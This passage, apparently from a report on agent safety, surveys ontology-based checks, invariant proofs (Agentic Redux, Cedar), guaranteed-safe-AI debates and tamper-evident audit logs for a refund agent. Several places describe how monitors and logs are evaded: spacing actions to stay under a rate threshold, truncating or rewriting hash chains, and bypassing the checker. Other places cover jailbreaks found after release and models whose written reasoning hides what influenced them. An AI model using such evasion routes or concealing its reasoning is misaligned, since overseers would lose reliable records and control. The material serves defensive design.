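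The process accepted 24 axioms, which stopped the last successful attacks on ASB. They had little effect on task completion there, which fell from 36.5% to 34.8% without attacks and rose from 31.8% to 32.5% under attack. The revised ontology also passed all six tests of whether it preserved earlier behaviour.

The shop could adopt most of this careful procedure, but it learns what an action requires by comparing cases where a condition is missing and the action can't go ahead with cases where the condition holds and it can. This works for an order number, because the refund tool fails without one. The tool will still pay a refund without a manager's approval, so the shop's rule about managers can't be learned from the tool's successes and failures. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, the system learns that sending an email requires a verified recipient. An ordinary email tool would send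 the message either way, so something in the training setup presumably already held back emails to unverified recipients.

The process is also limited by its fixed vocabulary. It can connect existing classes in new ways, but it can't add a class for promises, so a person would have to notice that the ontology needed one. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they have barely explored how SecureGARD behaves when tools change quickly.

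### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

The best evidence that formal work now takes less effort comes from software verification, the mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof.

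The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are small test programs that feed data into the libraries. They show that these programs won't crash on any input under 64 MB in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026).

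For comparison, experts spent years verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of code. Their proof covers everything the kernel's specification requires, whereas most of Claude's concern crashes and memory errors. Even so, nobody could have written 180 million lines of proof by hand at a reasonable cost. If writing axioms in a formal language were the main expense of an ontology, the shop would have little reason to worry about upkeep.

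### Checking an axiom against the world

Two features of the project made it especially suitable for AI. First, a computer can check each proof against the statement it is supposed to prove. If Claude makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and Claude can try again, so no person has to read all 180 million lines. Second, the statements were easy to obtain. Almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash, and OpenNET explains that software produced the statements from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on varied inputs to try to make it crash.

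An axiom like "store credit is a refund" has no such checker. Even if it is consistent with the other axioms, somebody has to ask the shop whether it is right.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe the same problem in software. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and modelling the program accurately. They write for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but they cite independent studies. In one, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into a formal language. The computer accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. In another, models wrote formal descriptions of real software that scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

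A translation can go wrong without any error message. In one of their examples, a model translated the false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). The model made $x$ a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. Since anything follows from an impossible assumption, the false claim became provable. A model that formalised the shop's policy could similarly write a rule that never applies to any refund, and the reasoner would report no error.

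A second model could review the axioms, but it would miss some errors. Tolmach and Klaus report that in a study of AI-written specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

Experiments can check some axioms against the world. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running a program and its formal model on the same inputs and comparing the results. The shop could do this with its refund tool in a test account. Requesting a refund of 250 and checking how much money moved would immediately reveal the change from cents to dollars. AI could run such tests every night for every tool, but the tests could not determine whether a $250 refund should need a manager's approval.

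AI should therefore reduce the hours an expert spends on each change, but not to zero. Suppose it drafts and tests every revision, and the expert needs only half an hour to confirm what the company wants. The expert's work for 200 tools then falls from 20 hours a month to five. But AI also makes it easier to write and revise the tools themselves. If the share of tools that change each month rises from 5% to 20%, the expert's work returns to 20 hours a month.

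## What can be proved about an agent's actions

Even if the shop's ontology is up to date and the owner has confirmed every rule in it, testing the agent covers only the requests that somebody thought to try. A proof can cover every possible request because it doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do. The usual method uses an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach.

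### Proof by invariant

Say the shop sets aside $1,000 a day for the agent's refunds. The invariant is that the day's payments never exceed $1,000. Writing $I(s)$ for "the invariant holds in state $s$", the proof has two parts:

$$I(s_0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{if } I(s) \text{ and } s \to s', \text{ then } I(s')$$

Here $s_0$ is the first state, and $s \to s'$ means that the system accepts a change from $s$ to $s'$. The day starts with no payments, so the invariant holds in $s_0$. The action check accepts a payment only if the new total is at most $1,000, so every accepted change preserves the invariant. The invariant therefore holds after any number of accepted changes.

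The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The agent could request a million refunds, or an attacker could take complete control of it, and the total would stay within $1,000. But the proof requires a complete list of the ways the total can change. If a clerk can also pay refunds from the same money by hand, without the check, the second part of the proof is false.

### Agentic Redux

Sterling, whose ontologies cover medical billing and the disclosure of security vulnerabilities, designed an agent architecture called Agentic Redux around this kind of proof. Each agent sees only the records that its job requires, and no agent can change a record directly. Agents propose changes to a "meta-agent", which despite its name is a deterministic program with a list of invariants. It handles one proposal at a time:

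1. It works out what the records would contain after the change.
2. It tests the invariants, in order, on this provisional version.
3. If an invariant fails, it leaves the records alone and either rejects the proposal or passes it to a person, depending on the invariant.
4. If they all hold, the provisional version replaces the old records.

It also logs each decision. It tests the result of a change rather than the agent's description of it, so it can catch some bugs in the code that makes the changes. If a bug recorded a $50 payment as $5,000, it would test the $5,000 figure.

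The invariants come from an ontology that an expert builds on Basic Formal Ontology. Each policy rule and each precondition of a process in the ontology becomes an invariant. One such precondition is that a patch must be developed before it is released. The processes also determine the agents' roles, since processes that use much the same records go to the same agent. Sterling suggests that the expert check the language model's conversion by following a case through its whole life and looking for steps that ought to be impossible but that no invariant blocks.

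In the first example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. Agent A can spend $45,000 and agent B can spend $60,000. If each checks its own records and sees that nothing has been spent, both appear to be within the budget, but together they spend $105,000. Database researchers call this error write skew.

In Agentic Redux, the meta-agent considers the two proposals one after the other. If A's comes first, the total rises to $45,000, and the meta-agent rejects B's because it would bring the total to $105,000. If B's comes first, it rejects A's. The total stays within the budget either way, but the order of arrival determines which purchase is approved, and the proof does not ensure that it is the more useful one.

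The architecture came from a problem with drug tests in Arizona's public health insurance program. A presumptive test detects a type of drug, such as opioids, while a more expensive definitive test identifies the particular drug. The number of definitive tests the program covers depends on how long ago the patient last tested positive. It covers three in a 90-day period if the last positive test was more than 90 days ago, and one every seven days if it was within the last 30 days.

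Sterling imagines a patient, David, whose last positive test was more than 90 days ago. His definitive test on March 23 is negative. On March 26 a presumptive test detects opioids, and the clinic orders a definitive test the same day to confirm the result. The program won't pay for this test, because the positive result has just moved David into the group that gets one definitive test every seven days, and his last definitive test was three days ago. A billing agent that still has David's old status would count it as the second of three allowed definitive tests and treat it as covered.

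In Sterling's design, separate agents handle lab orders, billing and the patient's status, and the meta-agent can see all three sets of records. But it still relies on somebody to enter the test result. If the billing proposal arrives before anyone has recorded David's positive test, the meta-agent will find his old status and approve the claim. A single set of records keeps agents from working with different versions of the facts, but the records can still be out of date.

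### What the theorem assumes

Sterling's main theorem extends the argument about the refund money to any list of invariants. If the first state satisfies them all, so does every state the system can reach, regardless of what the agents propose, what their models and tools return, or the order in which the proposals arrive. This holds because each step either leaves the records unchanged or makes a change that has just passed every test.

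The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The invariants express what the organisation wants. The system would enforce the mistyped $2,000 limit as faithfully as the correct one.
- Outside information is recorded faithfully. In the disclosure system, an outside authority gives each vulnerability an identification number. The meta-agent can insist that agents use the number on record, but it can't tell whether somebody copied it wrongly.
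- People who override the system also respect the invariants. A person who receives an escalated proposal may approve a change that breaks one, and the theorem then no longer applies. Sterling also assumes that all other activity stops until that person decides.
- The software behaves like the mathematical model. Sterling warns that real software has bugs and recommends a separate monitoring layer.

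An override can cause later proposals to fail. Suppose agent A has spent $45,000 and a person approves B's $60,000 even though it takes the total over the limit. The meta-agent tests the whole set of records each time, so every later proposal, even one that spends nothing, would fail the budget test until somebody reduces the total or raises the limit. The shop can avoid this by writing the exception into the rule. For example, "No refund above $200 without a manager's approval" still holds after a manager approves a larger refund.

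The theorem also does not guarantee usefulness. A meta-agent that rejected every proposal would satisfy it, and Sterling leaves the question of whether work eventually gets done to a later paper. Other methods have gaps too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 38 studies and found none that combined soundness, completeness, scalability, a sound link to meaning, and preserved usefulness.

### Three refunds of $90

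An invariant constrains only the quantity it mentions. The shop's rule concerns single refunds, so it allows three unapproved payments of $90 on a $270 coat, just as it allowed two of $120. The shop pays out $270 in total, but the proof is still correct because no single refund above $200 lacks approval in any state.

The repair is a cumulative rule. Let $R(o)$ be the set of refunds on order $o$, and let $L(o)$ be $200 unless a manager has approved a higher total for that order. The new invariant is

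$$\sum_{r \in R(o)} \mathrm{amount}(r) \le L(o) \quad \text{for every order } o$$

| Request | Rule for single refunds | Total on the order if paid | Cumulative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $90 | Allow | $90 | Allow |
| Second $90 | Allow | $180 | Allow |
| Third $90 | Allow | $270 | Hold for a manager |

This works for one order, but a customer who buys three coats in three orders can still collect $270 in refunds. The shop could instead add up refunds by customer account or by payment card, but one person can have several of either.

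Many cumulative rules must also specify a period of time. One of Sterling's invariants limits how many reports an organisation can send to the same software maintainer within a moving window. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes Agent-Lock, a check on agents that respond to cyberattacks. One of its rules calls in a person if an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions in under 60 seconds. An agent that took one every 25 seconds would never trigger this rule, though Agent-Lock also has separate limits for each machine and account. In tests on 50 synthetic incidents, Agent-Lock prevented all the harmful actions that an unprotected GPT-4 agent took. But the tests covered only the checks on individual plans, so they provide no evidence about the cumulative rules.

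Somebody has to foresee the need for each of these repairs, because an invariant can refer only to what the records contain. If the shop doesn't record which card received a refund, no rule can add up refunds by card. The shop will record the card only if somebody suspects that it matters. The total also depends on the ontology's classes. Suppose an agent gives two $90 refunds and $90 in store credit on the same order. Unless the ontology classifies store credit as a refund, the recorded total is $180 instead of $270.

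A crude limit requires less foresight. The daily cap of $1,000 applies to every payment the agent makes, whatever the reason, so it limits the loss even from tricks nobody has thought of. But it will also block legitimate refunds on a busy day. The shop could reasonably use the cap alongside more precise rules, to protect against gaps in them.

### Cedar and the source of the guarantee

Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses at its gateway, lets a checker make guarantees without an ontology. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the language leaves out features that would make policies hard to analyse. Policies have no general loops and no side effects, so the checker always halts and always gives the same answer to the same request with the same data and policies.

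The restrictions also let a program translate policies into formulas that a solver can decide. The solver can determine whether two sets of policies ever give different answers, and it produces an example if they do. In the designers' sample application, which manages to-do lists, a developer rewrites the policies. The solver finds that the old version let interns see which lists they owned, but the new one doesn't. Such questions took an average of 75 milliseconds to translate and solve.

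Comparing two versions of a rule could catch the mistake in AWS's example, which left out refunds of exactly $500. If somebody wrote the requirement a second time, as "at most $500", the solver would report a refund of exactly $500 as a difference. It can't determine which version is right, and it would find no difference if both contained the same mistake.

Cedar's designers proved its main properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs apply to a model of Cedar, and the working version is a separate program in Rust. The designers test the program thoroughly against the model, using large numbers of random inputs, but have not proved that the two always agree.

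Users can also undermine the protection by accident. Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. If the shop's prohibition looks up the approving manager's role, it can cause an error on R18, the $250 refund with no recorded approval. Cedar would then ignore the prohibition and allow the refund if another rule permitted it. A separate validator can catch this, because it requires a policy to check that optional information exists before using it, but the shop has to run the validator.

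A Cedar schema resembles a very simple ontology. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes the schema as fixing the vocabulary that policies may use, such as the types of things in an application. The schema has no axioms from which a reasoner could derive that a $240 refund is a large refund, and Cedar's guarantees don't require such axioms.

The proof of the theorem in Agentic Redux works for any invariants that a program can test, and no step of it uses Basic Formal Ontology. The guarantee comes from the small deterministic checker, so a programmer who wrote the same invariants without an ontology would get the same guarantee. The ontology helps people choose the invariants and settle what their terms mean. That may be very valuable, because a systematic search through the processes could turn up a precondition that a programmer would forget. But Sterling doesn't compare his invariants with ones written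 without an ontology, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

Using a reasoner inside the checker, for example to decide whether store credit is a refund, would also have a drawback, because the guarantee would then depend on the reasoner's code and every axiom it uses, as well as on the checker.

No checker of this type can prove that an agent follows certain rules. *Containment Verification* (2026) points out that such proofs cover only conditions on an action's type, its arguments and the system's state. They don't cover whether an email is truthful or manipulative, because that depends on what its text means.

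### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend proofs from records to the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

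Agentic Redux has a specification and a verifier, but its only world model is a set of records and the changes that agents can make to them. An AI system that controls a power grid would need a much richer model that predicts how the grid responds to each command.

The main argument for the proposal is that testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The guarantee doesn't have to be absolute, since it can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. If a plan is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model, it is safe in reality with a probability of at least

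$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If the model's error rate is 0.1% per step, the probability of no errors in 1,000 steps is only about 37%. The probability of avoiding harm may be higher, because not every error in the model causes harm. Even so, guarantees will probably be much stronger over short periods, after which the system must be verified again or shut down.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. The shop's refund limit would be at level 3, a hand-written rule for a limited property. They acknowledge that "harm" is much harder to specify, because people disagree about whether some cases count as harm and an action's effects can depend on many facts about the world.

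The best-funded attempt to develop these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that ARIA, a British government research agency, started in 2024, partly to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned phase to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general models were improving faster than expected (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the programme had moved £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

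The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. This seems sensible, since computer-checked proofs about software already work at scale, but success there would be little evidence that anyone can specify harm in the physical world.

### The objection from the physical world

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool showed that bugs in the software would not cause a failure, but it did not prove anything about the parachute or the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

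Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verifier could limit the risk from machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

Supporters answer that the model can be imprecise. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that it only has to err on the safe side, for example by predicting that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This is still beyond current methods, but it requires far less than simulating a human body.

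The cautious test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, as the reply acknowledges. This over-blocking could be worth accepting when the alternative is a pandemic. A larger problem is that the test covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into human cells, so the sequence doesn't need a viral protein to enter them.

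The reply also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller if observations depart from the model. The guarantee depends on the world model being right, and monitoring can reveal when it isn't. This weakens the objection, raised by one critic in the discussion of the reply, that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The backup must still act in time, which is easier when a machine is overheating than when a virus has already left the laboratory.

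Supporters have a stronger case when they choose narrower specifications. For a synthesiser, a ban on making known pathogens on a list is much easier to specify than a ban on making anything harmful. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) observes that limits on a robot's speed or location are easier to specify than the intent of a new instruction. Even a verified robot can act unsafely if its sensors report the wrong position.

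The reply concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. It suggests power grids and supply chains instead, where the science is better understood. Refund totals are also a good fit, because the shop's own software controls the payments. But the shop's agent is also a chatbot, and while a proof can show that it stays within limits on how many emails it sends and to whom, it can't show that a customer who reads one will form a true belief about their refund.

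## Audit trails written in an ontology's terms

Explaining to a customer why the shop held back their $250 on Tuesday requires an audit trail, a record of actions and decisions that an outsider can inspect afterwards. A proof that the agent stays within $1,000 a day doesn't explain that decision.

An auditor needs to know what the agent did, which version of the rule applied, which facts the check relied on, who authorised the action, and what the check refused. If the shop raised its limit from $200 to $250 in November, an unapproved refund of $240 broke the rule in October but not in December. Refusals matter because a list of completed payments looks the same whether the check refused fifty requests that day or none.

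*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for each entry: the proposed action, the policy check and its version, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the software versions, and who delegated the task. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the system should write each entry when the event happens, rather than reconstruct it after the work is complete.

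### One refund decision in two logs

Take R18, the $250 refund with no recorded approval. An ordinary log of tool calls might contain this entry:

```
{"time": "2026-11-10T10:04:31Z", "tool": "issue_refund",
 "args": {"order": "A1077", "amount": 25000}, "status": "held"}
```

The same decision in an ontology's terms could look like this, where `a` means "is a member of the class":

```
:decision5521 a :RefundDecision ;
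    prov:startedAtTime "2026-11-10T10:04:31Z"^^xsd:dateTime ;
    prov:wasAssociatedWith :actionCheck ;
    prov:used :R18, :approvalsRecord88, :refundPolicy_v7 ;
    :verdict :Held ;
    :missing :ManagerApproval .

:R18 a :LargeRefundRequest ;
    :amountUSD 250 ;
    :onOrder :A1077 ;
    prov:wasAttributedTo :shopAgent ;
    :rawCall "issue_refund(order=A1077, amount=25000)" .
```

An auditor can learn from the first entry that something stopped the call, but not which rule stopped it or why. They also have to know that the refund tool counts in cents. The longer entry identifies the policy version, the approvals record that the check searched, and the missing approval.

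The difference grows when a question covers several tools. Suppose the shop can also pay customers through a store-credit tool, which takes dollars in a field called `credit`, and a voucher tool, which takes dollars in a field called `value`. The auditor wants every payment above $200 that lacked a manager's approval. With the raw logs, they need a separate search for each tool and another for the approvals, and they have to know that all three tools exist. If the ontology classifies all three as payments, one query is enough:

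```
SELECT ?payment ?amount WHERE {
  ?payment a :Payment ; :amountUSD ?amount ;
           prov:startedAtTime ?paid .
  FILTER (?amount > 200)
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?payment prov:used ?approval .
    ?approval a :ManagerApproval ;
              prov:generatedAtTime ?given .
    FILTER (?given < ?paid) } }
```

The query correctly omits R18, because the check held it and no payment took place. The query also compares the approval and payment times, which OWL's axioms cannot do. Like the action check, it makes a closed-world assumption, so it would also list any payment whose approval nobody had recorded yet.

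Bindschaedler and colleagues compared searches of structured entries and plain logs on simulated incidents. A search of the plain logs for the policy check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, one of them relevant. A search for the delegation behind the command returned 13, also with one relevant. Queries on named fields in the structured entries returned only the right entries. The researchers chose the queries themselves, and they acknowledge that plain text logs are a weak baseline.

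Their system uses fixed fields and no ontology, so this is evidence for the value of consistent records, not of axioms. An ordinary database with one payments table could also answer the shop's question. The ontology helps more when the shop adds a fourth payment tool, because one new axiom makes every existing payment query include that tool's entries.

### PROV-O and its extensions to AI agents

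The `prov:` terms come from PROV-O, an OWL ontology that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013 for describing where things came from. It has three core classes. An entity is a thing such as a document or a piece of data. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is responsible for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or a program, so Maria and the LLM agent are both agents in this sense.

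A few relations connect them. An activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and an activity *was associated with* an agent. In the shop, the decision on R18 is an activity that used a request, an approvals record and a policy. The decision took place even though the refund did not, so PROV-O can describe refusals without special constructs. PROV-O has no terms for approvals, verdicts or refunds, so the shop has to supply its own.

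*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C model to LLM agents. It adds a subclass of agent for AI agents, activities for tool executions and calls to a model, and entities for prompts and responses. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. For each layer, a physics model scores several possible settings, and an AI agent picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one bad choice can spoil much of the part. An engineer can start from a faulty layer and follow the recorded links back to the prompt, scores and sensor readings behind it. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the example is better evidence that PROV-AGENT can represent such a process than that it helps engineers find real faults.

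*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, proposes a wider vocabulary. It keeps some of the W3C relations unchanged, such as "use" and "generate", and gives others a stricter meaning. It also adds relations, including "support" and "contradict", that connect evidence to claims. These are harder to record reliably. Software can log that the agent opened a photograph of a coat, but a person or a model has to judge whether the photograph supports the claim that the coat arrived torn.

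### What append-only and hash-linked logs detect

An auditor also needs a reason to believe that nobody changed the log. An append-only log prevents ordinary tampering because it accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. However, an administrator who controls the storage may be able to get around this restriction, and the log would then contain no sign of the change.

Hash-linking makes many such changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing even one character of the text gives a different code. Each entry $e_i$ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

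$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel e_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\parallel$ joins two pieces of text, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a verifier that recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first mismatch. If a clerk changes $250 to $150 in an old entry, the entry's recomputed hash no longer matches the stored one.

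The chain alone does not reveal that entries have been deleted from its end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system that screens DNA designs, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log that has lost its last ten entries looks like a shorter log. Somebody with full control of the log can also rewrite it from any point and recompute every later hash. To detect either change, an outsider needs a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries.

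| What somebody does | Hash chain alone | Chain with the latest hash held by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Edits or removes an entry in the middle | Detected | Detected |
| Cuts off the last entries | Not detected | Detected |
| Rewrites the log and recomputes the hashes | Not detected | Detected |
| Shows two auditors different versions | Not detected | Detected if both check the same outside copy |
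| Never logs an action | Not detected | Not detected |

The outside copy protects only the entries that existed when the outsider received it. If the shop sends its accountant the latest hash each evening, an intruder can still rewrite a day's entries before that evening's hash is sent.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a hash for every batch of 100 events on a public blockchain. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network. For an agent with 300 tasks a day and 20 calls per task, that would be about $50 a year. They recommend a public chain mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral third party. The shop could use its accountant as the third party instead.

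A permanent log can conflict with a customer's right to have personal data erased. *aiAuthZ* (2026) addresses this by hashing a digest of the sensitive content instead of the content itself. The operator can later erase the content without preventing verification of the chain. After that, the auditor can still confirm that the shop refused a request on a certain date, but can no longer check the erased details.

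### The audit-log theorem in Agentic Redux

Hash chains protect entries that already exist. Sterling's second theorem about Agentic Redux, the architecture in which agents propose changes and a deterministic meta-agent decides on them, concerns how entries get into the log. For every possible run, Sterling proves three main things:

- Each decision adds exactly one entry, with the action, the time, and whether the meta-agent approved, rejected or escalated it.
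- Each rejection or escalation includes the invariant that failed and an explanatory message.
- No other step adds an entry, and no step changes an existing one.

The proof is short because Sterling defines the meta-agent so that each of its three outcomes appends one entry. The theorem is still useful as a specification, since real logs often fail to meet it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that 9.66% of records disappeared without an error when two programs wrote to its log at once, and 31.32% when eight did. The theorem assumes that the system handles one decision at a time, which the software has to enforce.

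The formal log entry has no fields for the facts, the version of the rules, or the person with authority, all of which an auditor wants. In Sterling's informal description, each approval logs the new state of the records and a proof that the invariants hold, but the formal entry contains neither. An auditor who has the starting records and the exact version of the code that made the changes could recover the facts by replaying the log, because each change depends only on the old records, the action and the time.

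The entry also records only the first invariant that failed. Suppose a $250 refund lacks approval and would also take the day's payments over the $1,000 cap. If the shop lists the approval rule first, the entry will not include the cap, and a manager who counts refusals by rule will underestimate how often requests would exceed it.

The theorem does not cover an administrator who edits the file on disk, so the shop would also need a hash chain. Sterling also leaves the log's confidentiality out of scope. Like the proof of his first theorem, this proof does not use the ontology.

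### Wrong entries and missing entries

An audit log can be intact and still contain a wrong classification. If somebody has classified the partial-refund tool as a price adjustment instead of a payment, the log will record a $400 refund as an adjustment that needed no approval. The hashes will match, but an auditor who searches for payments will miss the refund.

This is why the longer entry for R18 includes the raw call. If the shop corrects the classification, it can apply the new classes to the old calls and rerun the query. A log that kept only the class would lack the information needed to find the mistake. The log should also mark which statements the reasoner inferred, because an open-world reasoner can infer an approval that nobody gave.

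An action that bypasses the check leaves no entry in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals and note that the log alone cannot reveal an event that never reached the recorder. They suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running. This would make it harder for the operator to disable the recorder, but they have not built this setup.

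The shop can audit payments more easily by comparing the log with the bank's records. Any payment that appears only in the bank's records bypassed the check. The shop can audit emails the same way, using the mail server's records. An agent with shell access is harder to audit this way because many of its actions leave no independent record.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

When the check holds R18, the logged reason is the actual cause, because the check is a deterministic program that returns "held" when it finds no approval. The agent's explanation for requesting the refund may not give the actual cause. It might write that the coat arrived torn, even though it made the request because the customer threatened to post a bad review.

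In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

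The evaluation group METR found more encouraging results later that year. When a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the model's reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. Deciding to offer a refund takes little reasoning, so the shop's case is probably closer to the simple hints. All these models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may explain their decisions better or worse.

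Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log, partly for privacy and partly because its form varies between models. PROV-AGENT keeps prompts and responses, so an auditor can see what the model was given, but not which part led to its choice. If a prompt contained thirty emails, the auditor would have to remove one at a time and run the model repeatedly to see whether its choice changed. That requires access to the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

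A related problem is that an agent can reach the right answer without taking the steps an auditor expects. In *From Business Events to Auditable Decisions*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues measured this in April 2026 on 11 types of business task. Their system, LOM-action, applies business rules to a copy of a company's ontology and computes its decision from the changed copy. They scored each system on its answers and on how well its tool calls matched the expected ones.

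| System | Correct answers | Match with the expected tool calls (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LOM-action | 93.82% | 98.74% |
| Doubao-1.8 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 80% | 24–36% |

On some simple tasks, the general models answered almost perfectly but had an F1 score of zero. Zhu and colleagues call such answers accidentally correct, though luck is unlikely to produce 98% accuracy. The models probably reached the answers by another route, which the score doesn't count. The expected calls also follow LOM-action's own procedure, and the company data was synthetic, so the gap probably overstates how badly the general models reasoned.

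The gap still matters to an auditor. If the shop's agent declares a $150 refund valid without looking up the order, it will often be right, but the log will contain no evidence for the decision. The score measures whether the expected steps took place, but it can't establish that the steps in a log caused the answer. That causal link is more plausible for LOM-action because a program computes the result from the steps.

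### Legal record-keeping duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to keep audit trails. *Article 12*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Suppliers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to activemind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

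None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

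The listed uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. An agent that issues refunds probably falls outside them, but one that decides which customers may buy on credit could well be covered.

Some older laws require logs whether or not AI is involved. US health-privacy rules, for example, require healthcare providers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, which would include the activity of a clinic's billing agents. The shop also has to keep ordinary accounts of its refunds, whether a person or an agent issues them.

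None of these laws requires an ontology. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that the Act doesn't prescribe a log format or specific fields. The exception is remote biometric identification, for which Article 12 lists minimum contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't require hash chains either.

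Technical standards may be more specific. Adam Leon Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft and that a European one was at an earlier stage (*Two standards, one architecture*). The European standard is planned for publication in May 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). The international draft includes a "supporting information model" for logged events (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*). An information model can standardise the names and fields of a log without containing any axioms, so a company could probably follow it with an ordinary database.
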